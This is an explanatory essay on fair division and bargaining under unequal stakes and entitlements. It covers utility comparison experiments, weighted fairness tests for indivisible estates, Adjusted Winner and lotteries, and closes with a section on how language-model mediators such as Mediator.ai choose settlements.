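An arbitrator who wants stakes to count has to put both parties' utilities on one scale. Pivato (2009) points out in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that a plain sum of utilities assumes that if Ana's utility is higher than Ben's, she is in some sense happier than he is.

Making this comparison doesn't automatically help the poorer party. Suppose Ana has 10 and Ben has a million, and the arbitrator accepts the logarithm of a person's money as a common measure of wellbeing. The egalitarian solution then gives Ana about 0.001 out of the 100, because that amount raises her wellbeing as much as the rest raises Ben's. Maximising the sum of their wellbeing gives her all 100, as does making their *final* levels of wellbeing as equal as possible. Equal gains favoured the large firm in Nalebuff's negotiation for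 the same reason.

One argument for comparing utilities is that bargainers already do so. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argues that bargaining tests how badly people want things as well as what they want, and that this makes their utilities comparable. Another argument is that other reasonable requirements can force the comparison. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) gives four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, which together imply that a solution must equalise gains on some scale. Refusing to compare utilities also has consequences, such as leaving Ana with 34 out of 100 when she had savings of 10.

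Rachmilevitch makes the best case against comparing the parties' utilities, defending scale invariance as a principle of justice. If Ana and Ben are dividing a pie, Ana's share shouldn't depend on how intensely Ben wants it, and neither should profit from the other's low willingness to pay. Maximizing the plain sum of utilities violates this principle badly, because it gives Ben every chip if each is worth even slightly more to him than to Ana.

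Comparing the parties' stakes or needs also raises practical problems. Willingness to pay is the easiest scale to use, but a poor person may offer less than a rich one for a medicine that both need equally. If the arbitrator instead asks people how much they care, they have a reason to exaggerate. The comparison is safest when it uses a result that a third party can check, such as hours of work lost or the cost of a treatment, and when both parties agree that this result is what the division is for.

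### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested which comparisons people accept. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who were given a question at the end of their entrance exam and had five minutes to choose an answer. In the question, Jones and Smith must share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they can't trade afterwards. They want the fruit only for its vitamin F. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind.

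Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams of vitamins. If neither gets any fruit without an agreement, the Nash solution gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which only 2 per cent chose. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution matches the majority's choice, but only by coincidence. In a second version, Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. This only rescales his benefit, so neither solution changes. But 82 per cent of the 146 people who answered this version gave Jones 4 grapefruit, which again equalises the vitamins, and only 7 per cent gave him 8.

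An arbitrator could reproduce these answers with a weighted Nash solution by giving Smith twice Jones's weight in the first version and five times Jones's weight in the second. These are the ratios between the vitamins that Jones and Smith get from a grapefruit, 100 to 50 and 100 to 20. So the arbitrator has to compare the two men's needs before she can choose the weights, and once she has done that, the egalitarian solution gives the same answer without weights.

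Yaari and Bar-Hillel then presented the same numbers as tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either, or 20 cents in a second version.

| Division | Needs, Smith at 50 | Needs, Smith at 20 | Tastes, Smith at 50 | Tastes, Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalises the two men's numbers | 82% | 82% | 28% | 6% |
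| Gives Jones all the grapefruit | 2% | 3% | 35% | 47% |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 122 | 102 |

Most people were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism but not for a lack of enthusiasm. No bargaining solution can reproduce this difference from the utilities alone, because they are identical in both cases. The arbitrator also needs to know what the utilities measure, which can be hard to determine. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials. Someone who shares a budget with the sculptor might call this a taste even if he calls it a need.

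Labelling the numbers as needs isn't always enough to make most people equalise utilities either. In another problem, Jones needs vitamins from both fruits and Smith needs only the one in avocados, but the possible pairs of utilities are the same as in the first problem. Only 37 per cent of 110 respondents equalised the utilities. Another 38 per cent chose the pair that 2 per cent had chosen before, which in this problem comes from splitting the avocados six and six. Since avocados were the only fruit both men could use, many respondents may simply have seen this as an equal division of the disputed fruit.

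Support for equalising needs also had a limit. When Smith's body got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, giving both the same amount of vitamins would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit. Just 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose that split, while another 27 per cent let Jones keep 6. Jones's condition was the same in every version, and many people evidently thought he should not have to give up almost everything because Smith's was worse.

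The questions were hypothetical, and the respondents had nothing to gain from their answers. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel usually got similar results from lecture audiences trained in economics.

### When bargainers know each other's prizes

Other experiments show that stakes also matter when people bargain over their own money. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, asked pairs of players to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize. Someone who can win only that prize or nothing wants the best chance of winning it, whatever they think about risk, so the number of tickets measures the player's utility.

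In one game, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. Changing the size of a prize changes only the scale of a player's utility, so the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets. For their expected winnings to be equal, the player with the smaller prize would need 75 tickets and the other 25. The players bargained anonymously by computer and could send each other messages.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the results. In the eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, the player with the *larger* prize got 2.5 more tickets on average, which is close to an even split. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the *smaller* prize got 34.6 more. The utilities and rules were the same in both conditions, so the information about the prizes caused the difference.

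Nydegger and Owen had earlier found an even stronger effect when pairs bargained face to face over 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player received 40 cents.

Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment replaced the tickets with chips worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. In the simplest game, they divided 100 chips. The player with the one-cent chips got about 35 more when both players knew the values, and on average no more when each knew only their own. In another game, the first player could get up to 150 chips but the second only up to 75, and both knew this. Scale invariance and symmetry require 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second. But pairs who didn't know each other's cash values still got nearly equal numbers of chips. Players seem to have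 equalised whatever they could both observe, whether money or chips.

They generally didn't waste anything for the sake of equality. In a lottery game, one player could take up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither player's share limited the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30. Only one pair stopped at 30 each, as the proportional solution with equal weights would require.

In all of these games, the person with more to gain from each ticket or chip ended up with no more of them than the other person. A mediator who tells both sides what the deal is worth to each of them may therefore move the agreement towards equal gains, even if she proposes nothing. Before disclosing the stakes, she should decide whether they ought to affect the split.

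### Three ways to meet a need

A need is usually for a specific amount. Suppose Ana must have 40 for rent and Ben has no urgent expenses. The arbitrator could give Ana a larger weight, say 3:2, split the money equally but guarantee Ana at least 40, or pay Ana 40 first and then divide the rest equally. The table gives Ana's award and then Ben's.

| What the arbitrator does | 50 available | 100 available | 1,000 available |
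|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Ana 3:2 | 30 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 600 / 400 |
| Guarantees Ana at least 40 | 40 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 500 / 500 |
| Pays Ana 40 first, then splits the rest | 45 / 5 | 70 / 30 | 520 / 480 |

The weight works badly because it leaves Ana short of the rent when there is little money and gives her 200 more than Ben when there is plenty. The guarantee changes the award only when an equal split would leave her need unmet, so it fits a case like rent, where the need ends once she has paid. Paying for the need first is better when covering it from her own share would leave Ana with less to spend as she likes than Ben. If she has to spend 40 on treatment for a disability, splitting 100 equally leaves her with 10 to spend as she likes and Ben with 50. Paying for the treatment first leaves them with 30 each.

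Setting Ana's disagreement point at 40 would give the same awards as paying her 40 first. But it would be inaccurate, because she wouldn't have 40 if the talks failed. Her true disagreement point may be worse than Ben's. If she would be evicted without an agreement and lose 20, it is −20, and the Nash solution gives her only 40 of the 100. Accounting for her need accurately in the disagreement point therefore lowers her award.

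Moving the disagreement point also fails when someone needs more of a good to get the same benefit from it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel calculated the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions for Jones and Smith from three starting points: no fruit for either, half of every fruit for each, and only the avocados for Smith. For each starting point, neither solution's division changed when Smith's body got 20 milligrams from a fruit instead of 50. Need like Smith's justifies a larger share of the good itself, up to whatever limit is fair to Jones.

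None of these methods shows that Ben is the one who should pay. A family dividing an inheritance or a charity distributing food may reasonably treat need as the main consideration. In a business partnership, Ben can reply that Ana's rent is not a cost of the venture, and that any help she is owed should come from her family or the state. An arbitrator who uses Ben's share to meet Ana's need should be able to point to a relationship, a law or an earlier agreement that makes Ben responsible for it.

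## How are indivisible goods divided under unequal entitlements?

Laws and earlier agreements often fix each party's entitlement, the fraction of the whole that the party is due. Suppose a will leaves Ana two thirds of an estate and Ben one third. If the estate were 12 in cash, Ana would get 8 and Ben 4. But it consists of a boat that they both value at 6, and a car and a piano that they both value at 3 each. Ana can get items worth 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12, but not 8.

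Indivisible goods can be impossible to divide equally even when entitlements are equal. If two siblings are each due half of an estate that consists of one piano, one of them gets it and the other gets nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker fairness tests that some allocation can pass. Suksompong explains in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that most of these tests have several weighted versions for unequal entitlements, which often conflict.

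### Tests for equal entitlements

These are the main tests and rules when everyone has an equal entitlement, assuming that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values.

- *Envy-freeness*: nobody values another party's bundle more than their own.
- *Envy-freeness up to one item*: if Ben envies Ana, removing some single item from her bundle would end his envy.
- *Maximin share*: a party imagines sorting the items into as many bundles as there are parties, making the worst bundle as good as possible. The value of that worst bundle is the party's maximin share, and everyone must get at least their own.
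- *Maximum Nash welfare*: the arbitrator picks the allocation with the largest product of the parties' values, as in the Nash solution.

If Ana and Ben had equal entitlements, one of them would take the boat and the other would take the car and the piano. Each would get 6, and this division passes all three tests and has the largest product.

### Weighted envy

To adapt envy-freeness to unequal entitlements, Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, divide each bundle's value by its owner's weight. Let Aᵢ be the bundle that party i receives, vᵢ(X) party i's value for a bundle X, and wᵢ party i's weight, here 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. An allocation is weighted envy-free if, for every pair of parties i and j,

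vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ

Ana must value her bundle at least twice as much as Ben's, and Ben must value his at least half as much as Ana's. Since they agree on what each item is worth, only a split worth 8 to Ana and 4 to Ben would satisfy both of them.

The weaker version lets us remove one item g from the other party's bundle before comparing:

vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)/wⱼ

Suppose Ana gets the boat and the car, worth 9, and Ben gets the piano, worth 3. Ben envies Ana because half of 9 is 4.5, more than his 3. Without the boat, her bundle is worth 3, and half of that is 1.5, less than his 3, so the allocation passes.

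A person can have weighted envy without wanting to trade places. Suppose Ana's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1, and they divide three identical items. If Ana gets two and Ben gets one, she has weighted envy toward him because she is due three times as much as he is, but she wouldn't swap her two items for his one. A well-known algorithm for equal entitlements removes envy by having people swap bundles, but Chakraborty and colleagues show that it fails when entitlements differ.

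### Why not just copy Ana?

An arbitrator might try to avoid weights by replacing Ana with two copies of her, since a weight of 2 in the Nash solution has the same effect as two copies. With divisible goods, such as land, this also prevents envy, adjusted for entitlements. The arbitrator finds an envy-free division among the two copies and Ben, then gives Ana both copies' plots. Ben values his plot at least as much as either of hers, so he values it at least half as much as the two together. Each copy values its own plot at least as much as Ben's, so Ana values her land at least twice as much as his.

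Now suppose there are three indivisible items, worth 10, 10 and 1 to everyone. If Ana's copies choose first, each takes a 10 and Ben gets the 1. This is envy-free up to one item among the three of them, because removing a copy's only item leaves nothing to envy. But Ana now has 20 in total. If we remove one of her items, half of what remains is 5, which is more than Ben's 1, so the allocation fails the weighted test. The tests differ because copying Ana let us ignore one item per copy, and so two of hers.

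Nash welfare has a similar problem. With copies, we multiply the values of three separate bundles, and the product is 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 no matter who gets the 1. If we instead square the value of Ana's whole bundle, the product is 20² × 1 = 400 when she has both 10s and 11² × 10 = 1,210 when Ben has one of the 10s. The two methods agree for divisible goods because we can always split Ana's bundle evenly between her copies, but we can't evenly split an indivisible 10 and 1.

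Copying also becomes impractical when the entitlements don't reduce to a ratio of small whole numbers. If Ana were entitled to 62 per cent, the arbitrator would need 31 copies of her and 19 of Ben, and most of them would get none of the three items.

### Taking turns

A better method is to let the parties take turns choosing, with more turns for the party who is due more. Chakraborty and colleagues give each turn to whoever has the lowest value of

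tᵢ/wᵢ

where tᵢ is the number of items that party i has already picked. For the estate, this works as follows.

1. Nobody has picked anything, so both ratios are zero. Ana wins the tie because her name comes first, and she takes the boat.
2. Ana's ratio is now 1/2 and Ben's is 0. Ben takes the piano.
3. Ana's ratio is 1/2 and Ben's is 1. Ana takes the car.

Ana ends up with 9 and Ben with 3. With more items, the order Ana, Ben, Ana would repeat. For the items worth 10, 10 and 1, this order gives Ana 11 and Ben 10.

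The result is always weighted envy-free up to one item. After her first pick, Ana never gets more than two picks for each one Ben has already made, and he values each of his picks at least as much as anything she takes later. His bundle is therefore worth at least half as much to him as hers without that first pick. The same reasoning applies to Ana if we ignore Ben's first pick.

The tie in step 1 affects who gets what. If Ben had gone first, he would have taken the boat, and Ana would have got the car and the piano. They would have had 6 each, which also passes the test. Taking turns can be wasteful, because someone who likes two items equally may take the one the other person badly wants. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when items' values add up, some allocation always passes the test without waste, meaning no other allocation would help one party without hurting another.

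### Who gains from the rounding?

Ben's complaint about Ana's 9 would also disappear if, instead of removing her boat, we gave him a copy of it. With equal entitlements, removing and copying an item lead to the same test. With unequal ones they don't, and Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, define a range of tests between the two. For a number x from 0 to 1, party i must satisfy

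[vᵢ(Aᵢ) + (1 − x)vᵢ(g)]/wᵢ ≥ [vᵢ(Aⱼ) − x·vᵢ(g)]/wⱼ

for some item g in party j's bundle. Setting x = 1 gives the test that removes an item, and x = 0 gives the one that copies it. A higher x protects parties with small entitlements, and a lower x protects those with large ones.

The choice of x can make a large difference. Suppose three parties with weights of 4, 1 and 1 divide three identical items, so that they are due 2, ½ and ½. The only allocation that passes at x = 1 gives each party one item, while the only one that passes at x = 0 gives the first party all three. For each value of x, there is always at least one allocation that passes, but for any two different values, there are problems in which no allocation passes at both.

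An arbitrator who knows the entitlements must therefore also decide who should gain from the rounding. The paper suggests x = ½ as a natural middle ground, where the parties take turns as before but with half a pick added to each person's count. This matches Webster's method for distributing parliamentary seats, which is the only unbiased method under several definitions of bias. In the example, it gives two items to the first party and the third to one of the others. It also gives Ana the first pick of the estate without a tie, because her ratio starts at 0.25 and Ben's at 0.5.

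### Shares that each party can expect

Ben may care less about Ana's bundle than about the minimum he can expect. With equal entitlements, that minimum is the maximin share. In 2019 Alireza Farhadi and colleagues proposed a weighted version, which is

max over allocations Z of [ min over parties j of (wᵢ/wⱼ)·vᵢ(Zⱼ) ]

To calculate her weighted maximin share, Ana imagines sorting the items into one bundle for herself and one for Ben. She doubles the value of Ben's bundle and takes the lower of the two numbers. If her bundle is worth 9 and Ben's is worth 3, the numbers are 9 and 6. If both bundles are worth 6, the numbers are 6 and 12. The lower number is 6 in both cases, and no other split raises it, so her weighted maximin share is 6. Ben's is 3.

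This share depends on every party's entitlement, which can make it far less than the party is due. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, give the example of a person with 99 per cent of the entitlements who divides 100 identical items with 100 other people. With 101 people and 100 items, somebody must get nothing in any allocation, so this share is zero even for the person who is due 99 items.

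A simpler alternative scales the ordinary maximin share by entitlement. That share is 6 for both heirs, so Ana's scaled share is 6 × 2 × ⅔ = 8 and Ben's is 6 × 2 × ⅓ = 4. No allocation of this estate gives both heirs at least their scaled shares.

Babaioff and colleagues propose the AnyPrice share instead. Suppose someone who wants to leave Ben with as little as possible sets prices for the items that add up to 1. Ben's budget is his entitlement, and he buys the best bundle he can afford. The AnyPrice share is what he gets at the worst possible prices p:

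min over p of [ max vᵢ(S), for bundles S that cost at most bᵢ ]

Here bᵢ is party i's entitlement as a fraction of 1. Ben has a third to spend. Whatever the prices, at least one of the three items costs a third or less, so he can always buy something worth at least 3. If the boat costs ½ and the other two items cost ¼ each, he can't do better than 3, so his share is 3. Ana has two thirds to spend. She can buy goods worth 6 at those prices, and no other prices leave her with less, so her share is 6.

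The AnyPrice share can be larger than a share based on treating one person as several identical people. In their example, five items are worth 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 to someone who is due two fifths. If she thinks of herself as two people out of five, she sorts the items into five bundles and expects to get the worst two, which are worth 1 together. But whatever the prices are, she can afford either the item worth 2 or two of the items worth 1, so her AnyPrice share is 2.

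The AnyPrice share can also give strange results, as Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong point out. Suppose two items are worth 40 and 60, and the parties are due 40 and 60 per cent. Giving each party the matching item seems obviously right, but giving both items to the second party would also pass the test. If each item costs ½, the first party can't afford either, so its AnyPrice share is zero.

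### Weighted Nash welfare

The tests so far can accept several allocations. Maximum weighted Nash welfare usually picks one, by maximising the product of

vᵢ(Aᵢ)^wᵢ

over all the parties. For the estate, the product is 9² × 3 = 243 when Ana gets 9, 6² × 6 = 216 when each gets 6, and 3² × 9 = 81 when Ben gets 9. It is zero if either gets nothing. The rule therefore gives Ana 9 and Ben 3.

The table compares that allocation with one in which Ana takes the boat and Ben takes the rest. The last row shows how far the worse-off party falls below its entitlement, as a percentage of the estate.

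| Test | Ana 9, Ben 3 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted envy-freeness | fails for Ben | fails for Ana |
| Weighted envy-freeness up to one item | passes | passes |
| Weighted maximin share (6 and 3) | passes | passes |
| Scaled maximin share (8 and 4) | Ben gets three quarters of his | Ana gets three quarters of hers |
| AnyPrice share (6 and 3) | passes | passes |
| Weighted Nash welfare | 243 | 216 |
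| Largest shortfall | 8.3 points | 16.7 points |

An equal split passes three of the tests even though Ana is due twice as much as Ben, so an arbitrator can't defend an award just by showing that it passes them. The last row is easier to explain to the heirs. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong propose a rule that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. When the items are identical, the rule always gives each party the number it is due, rounded up or down.

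Weighted Nash welfare doesn't always divide indivisible goods well. If two parties with weights of 1 and 4 divide seven identical items, they are due 1.4 and 5.6 items. The rule gives them 1 and 6, because 1 × 6⁴ is slightly more than 2 × 5⁴. Even if we remove one of the second party's items, that party still has 5/4 items per unit of weight, while the first has 1, so the allocation isn't weighted envy-free up to one item. It does pass a weaker test, in which we may either remove an item from the envied party's bundle or add a copy of it to the envious party's. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that weighted Nash welfare always passes this test.

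Babaioff and colleagues describe a worse failure. Three people divide two good items and a nearly worthless one that only the third person wants. If she gets a good item, one of the others gets nothing of value and the product is zero. Maximising the product ensures that everyone gets something, which is useful when people divide money. Here it leaves her with only the nearly worthless item, even if she is entitled to 99 per cent of the whole.

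### What can an arbitrator guarantee?

The next table gives the guarantees for any problem in which values add up, with n parties.

| Test | Equal entitlements | Unequal entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness up to one item | always possible | always possible |
| Envy-freeness up to *any* item | always possible for up to three parties, open beyond that | can be impossible for two parties |
| Maximin share | at least 7/9 of it for everyone | only 1/n of the weighted version |
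| AnyPrice share | more than 2/3 of it | at least 3/5 of it |

Researchers are still improving several of these results. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, raised the guaranteed fraction of the maximin share from just over 3/4 to 10/13 (76.9 per cent). *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (2025) raised it to 7/9 (77.8 per cent). In some problems with n people, no allocation can give everyone more than 1 − 1/n⁴ of their maximin share.

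The 1/n guarantee in the third row can't be improved for either the weighted maximin share or the scaled one. With ten parties, it guarantees each only a tenth of their share. Chores are easier. *Constant Weighted Maximin Share Approximations for Chores* (Li, Wang and Xing, 2025) gives a guarantee that doesn't get worse as the number of parties grows.

The AnyPrice guarantee is much more useful in large groups. Babaioff and colleagues prove it with a bidding game in which entitlements serve as budgets. In each round, the highest bidder takes any items they want and pays their bid for each one. Anyone can secure 3/5 of their AnyPrice share however the others bid. Someone whose entitlement bᵢ is above a third can secure 1/(2 − bᵢ) of it, which is three quarters for Ana. With only two parties, an allocation can give both their full share. Suksompong lists the best possible fraction for larger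 groups as an open problem.

Envy-freeness up to any item is stricter than the usual version because the envy must disappear whichever item we remove from the envied bundle. Even with equal entitlements, *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) found a case with three parties and eight items in which this is impossible, though the items in that case partly duplicate one another. When a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) guarantees everyone a bundle worth at least 64.77 per cent of what the test requires. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) reports that raising that figure above two thirds can mean accepting waste.

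When a bundle's value isn't the sum of its items' values, even the one-item test may be impossible to pass under unequal entitlements. Suppose Ana and Ben divide six bicycles. Ana has a weight of 2 but can use only one bicycle, while Ben values every bicycle equally. If Ben gets two or more, Ana counts as envious even after we remove one, although she has no use for another. If Ben gets at most one, he envies Ana's five or six, even after we remove one. No allocation passes the test, but if Ana got one bicycle and Ben got five, neither would have reason to complain. An arbitrator should therefore ask whether the parties could use more items before relying on the formula.

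Finding the allocation with the highest weighted Nash welfare is also hard for large estates. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) reports that the best general algorithm for additive values gets within a factor of about 1.445 of the maximum. For two heirs and twelve items, a computer can find the exact maximum by checking all 4,096 allocations.

### Adjusted Winner

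If the heirs can share one item, they can get exactly what they are due. Adjusted Winner is a procedure for two parties that the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s. Brams and Taylor (1999), in *Computer-based method for the fair division of ownership of goods*, describe these steps for equal entitlements:

1. Each party secretly distributes 100 points over the items.
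2. Each item goes to whoever gave it more points.
3. Whoever is ahead on points hands items to the other, starting with the one whose two bids have the ratio closest to 1, until their totals are equal. They may have to divide one item to get there.

In one example, Bob gives three items 6, 67 and 27 points, and Carol gives them 5, 34 and 61. Bob starts with the first two items, worth 73 points to him, and Carol starts with the third, worth 61 to her. He gives her the first item, which leaves him with 67 points and her with 66. He then gives her 1 per cent of the second item, and each has 66.3 points by their own valuation.

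Both parties get the same fraction of the value they place on all the goods together, and nothing is wasted. If both would get nothing without an agreement, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Brams and Taylor mention that a will could entitle one party to more, but they don't explain how to adjust the procedure. The natural change is to stop transferring goods when the parties' point totals are proportional to their entitlements, which gives the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Bob is entitled to two thirds, he should have twice as many points as Carol. He has 73 to her 61, so she gives him about a third of her item. Bob then has 81.9 points and Carol has 40.9, and each gets 23 per cent more than their entitlement.

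In Ana and Ben's estate, Ana could take the boat and the car and give Ben a one-third interest in the car. They would then have exactly 8 and 4. Or she could keep the whole car and pay him 1 in cash.

The procedure depends on both people reporting their points honestly. Suppose Bob values two items equally and Carol values them at 70 and 30. If both are honest, each gets 58.3 points. If Carol knows Bob's points in advance, she can claim to value the items at 51 and 49, which gets her 69.3 of her true points and leaves Bob with 50.5 of his. Brams and Taylor think people will rarely know enough to try this, since a wrong guess can hurt the person who lies. But a divorcing couple may know each other's tastes well, so a mediator should at least keep the points secret until both have submitted them.

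When the parties can't share any item, they can use the version by Chakraborty and colleagues. It orders the items by the ratio of the first party's value to the second's, and the first party takes items in that order until it no longer envies the other by more than one item. The result is weighted envy-free up to one item and wastes nothing, but it can depend on which party is listed first. In Bob and Carol's example with weights of 2:1, Bob gets only the second item, worth 67 points, if he is listed first, but he gets both the first and second items, worth 73 points in total, if Carol is listed first. An arbitrator should run the procedure both ways and give a reason for choosing one result.

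### Drawing lots

A lottery can also give each heir the right amount on average. If Ana gets 9 and Ben gets 3 with probability two-thirds, and each gets 6 otherwise, Ana expects 8 and Ben expects 4. Both possible results are weighted envy-free up to one item.

Suksompong reports that an arbitrator can always find a lottery that is weighted envy-free on average, but may have to accept a looser standard for the allocation it selects. Ben's envy might disappear only if we moved an item from Ana's bundle to his. This standard is looser because moving the item helps Ben more than just removing it from Ana's bundle or just giving him a copy.

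*On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations* (2026) points out another difficulty, which arises with very valuable items. Everyone needs some chance of winning such an item, but a win by someone with a tiny entitlement can hurt the others' claims. Suppose Ana, Cara and Ben divide three equally valuable houses, with entitlements of 60, 39 and 1 per cent. Cara's AnyPrice share is one house, because at least one of the three must cost a third of the total or less. If Ben wins a house and leaves, the remaining two could each cost half of the new total. Cara's entitlement is then 39/99, which is less than half, so her AnyPrice share falls to nothing. To protect her, the arbitrator has to guarantee her a house before drawing lots for the other two.

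## What do current AI mediators treat as fair?

Every rule for dividing an estate starts from what each item is worth to each heir. In most disputes nobody has those values, and few people could put numbers on a settlement that includes a price, a deadline and an apology. Language models can interview the parties in ordinary words and estimate what they want, so developers have begun to build AI mediators with these models.

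Some AI mediators choose a settlement with an explicit formula, and the formula shows what they treat as fair. Others interview the parties, suggest terms or try to calm an argument, but have no rule for dividing the gains. We can judge what these mediators treat as fair only by the terms they propose and the agreements people reach with their help.

### Nash's formula and a language model

Ian Clarke, who founded the Freenet computer network, launched Mediator.ai on 20 April 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI*. In the launch post, *Show HN*, he says he came across the Nash solution after negotiating a prenuptial agreement, when he wanted a more systematic way to reach a final text. But Nash's formula needs a utility for every possible agreement, which even experts struggle to produce. Clarke later realised that language models are bad at estimating utilities directly but good at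 comparing two drafts.

Mediator.ai works in four steps.

1. A language model interviews each party about what they want.
2. The software compares draft agreements from each party's point of view and uses the comparisons to estimate how much utility each draft would give that party.
3. A genetic algorithm looks for better drafts. This is a search method that keeps the most successful candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.
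4. The Nash solution provides the score, so a draft does well if the product of the parties' estimated gains is large. The parties see the best draft, and either of them can refuse it.

Clarke describes the goal as an agreement that all parties are likely to accept, and he mentions no way to give one of them extra weight. The procedure he describes is therefore the symmetric Nash solution. A programmer could easily change that by squaring Ana's estimated gain before multiplying it by Ben's, which would give her twice his weight.

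Equal weights can produce unequal shares, as the website's own example shows. Maya and Daniel, fictional partners in a bakery, had agreed to split the business 50/50. A year and a half later, Maya wants 70/30, Daniel wants to keep the original terms, and the software proposes 60/40. Several readers of the launch post thought this was just the midpoint between the two demands. Clarke replied that the proposal also gives Daniel a way back to 50 per cent and includes a salary for management.

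Daniel's best argument is that they already had an agreement, and Maya's is that she has done more of the work since. Either fact can enter Nash's formula only through the partners' utilities or disagreement points. If the original contract still gives Daniel half of the business when the talks fail, that half is his disagreement point, and the other terms have to make up for the tenth of the business he loses. If the software instead assumes that the partnership would collapse, the contract gives him no protection.

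The second step has a more technical weakness, because comparisons show only how each person ranks the drafts. Suppose Ana prefers draft A to B and B to C, Ben has the opposite order, and failing to agree is worth zero to both. If each step up the ranking adds one unit, the three drafts are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Ana and 1, 2 and 3 to Ben. Draft B wins because its product is 4, while the others have a product of 3. But if B is only slightly better than each person's worst draft, worth 1.1 to both, its product is 1.21 and it comes last. Ana and Ben would answer every comparison the same way in both cases.

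Software that starts from such comparisons therefore has to assume something about how *much* better one draft is than another, and the assumption can decide the settlement. Following von Neumann and Morgenstern, it could also ask about gambles. If Ana prefers B to a coin toss between A and C, she values B more than the average of A and C.

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, also aim at the Nash solution, but they start from data on past bargaining. They point out that AI systems trained on such data often learn people's mistakes and propose deals that waste possible gains. Their system generates divisions with a diffusion model, the kind of AI that many image generators use, and guides the model towards the Nash solution.

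This should reduce waste, but people also depart from the Nash solution for good reasons. The students in Gächter and Riedl's experiment did so when they gave weight to the quiz winner's larger claim, and an AI system with that target would treat this as another mistake to correct.

### Searching without utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with comparisons by never estimating utilities. Its mediator starts with a draft agreement and finds out which small change each party would like most. It needs only the direction of that change, not how much the party would gain from it, and can work out the direction by asking whether the party prefers other drafts to the current one.

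Simply adding up the directions the parties request doesn't work, because opposite requests cancel out. When Ana and Ben divide 100, Ana always wants more for herself and Ben always wants more for himself, so a first draft that gives Ana 90 never changes.

Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each party's direction by how far the current draft is from that party's ideal agreement. If x is the current draft, xᵢ* is party i's ideal and gᵢ is their preferred direction, with a length of 1, the next draft is

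x + α × [ ‖x − x₁*‖·g₁ + … + ‖x − xₙ*‖·gₙ ]

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose α is 0.1 and Ana starts with 90. She is 10 away from her ideal of 100 and Ben is 90 away from his, so the draft moves by 0.1 × (10 − 90) = −8, to 82. The next step takes it to 75.6, and it keeps approaching 50, where the two distances are equal.

Ana's risk aversion cut her share of the good from half to a third under the Nash solution, but it doesn't change her share under the direction method. She still always wants more of the good, so her preferred direction is the same and she gets half. Gupta and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that no method that uses only directions can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

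Their version of the symmetry axiom requires the solution to be "invariant to permuting the agents' order", and they prove that their method satisfies it. This is the stricter condition that Kıbrıs calls anonymity. Listing Ben first makes no difference because the formula treats every party's term the same way. A mediator who wanted to favour Ana could multiply her term by 2. Twice her distance from her ideal would then equal Ben's distance from his, which gives her 66.7 of the 100, as most of the weighted solutions do at 2:1.

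But the formula has no disagreement point. In the court example, Ana expected 70 from a trial and Ben expected 10. The direction method would still propose 50 each, which Ana would refuse. The mediator can fix this by first removing every draft that either of them would reject. The remaining drafts give Ana between 70 and 90, and the method picks 80, as the Nash solution did.

Replacing utilities with distances also creates a new comparison to justify. With two parties, the method stops at an efficient agreement that is equally far from each party's ideal. If an agreement covers price and delivery date, the mediator has to decide how large a price difference counts as much as a one-day difference in delivery. Measuring time in hours instead of days makes the differences in date numerically larger and can change the settlement, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

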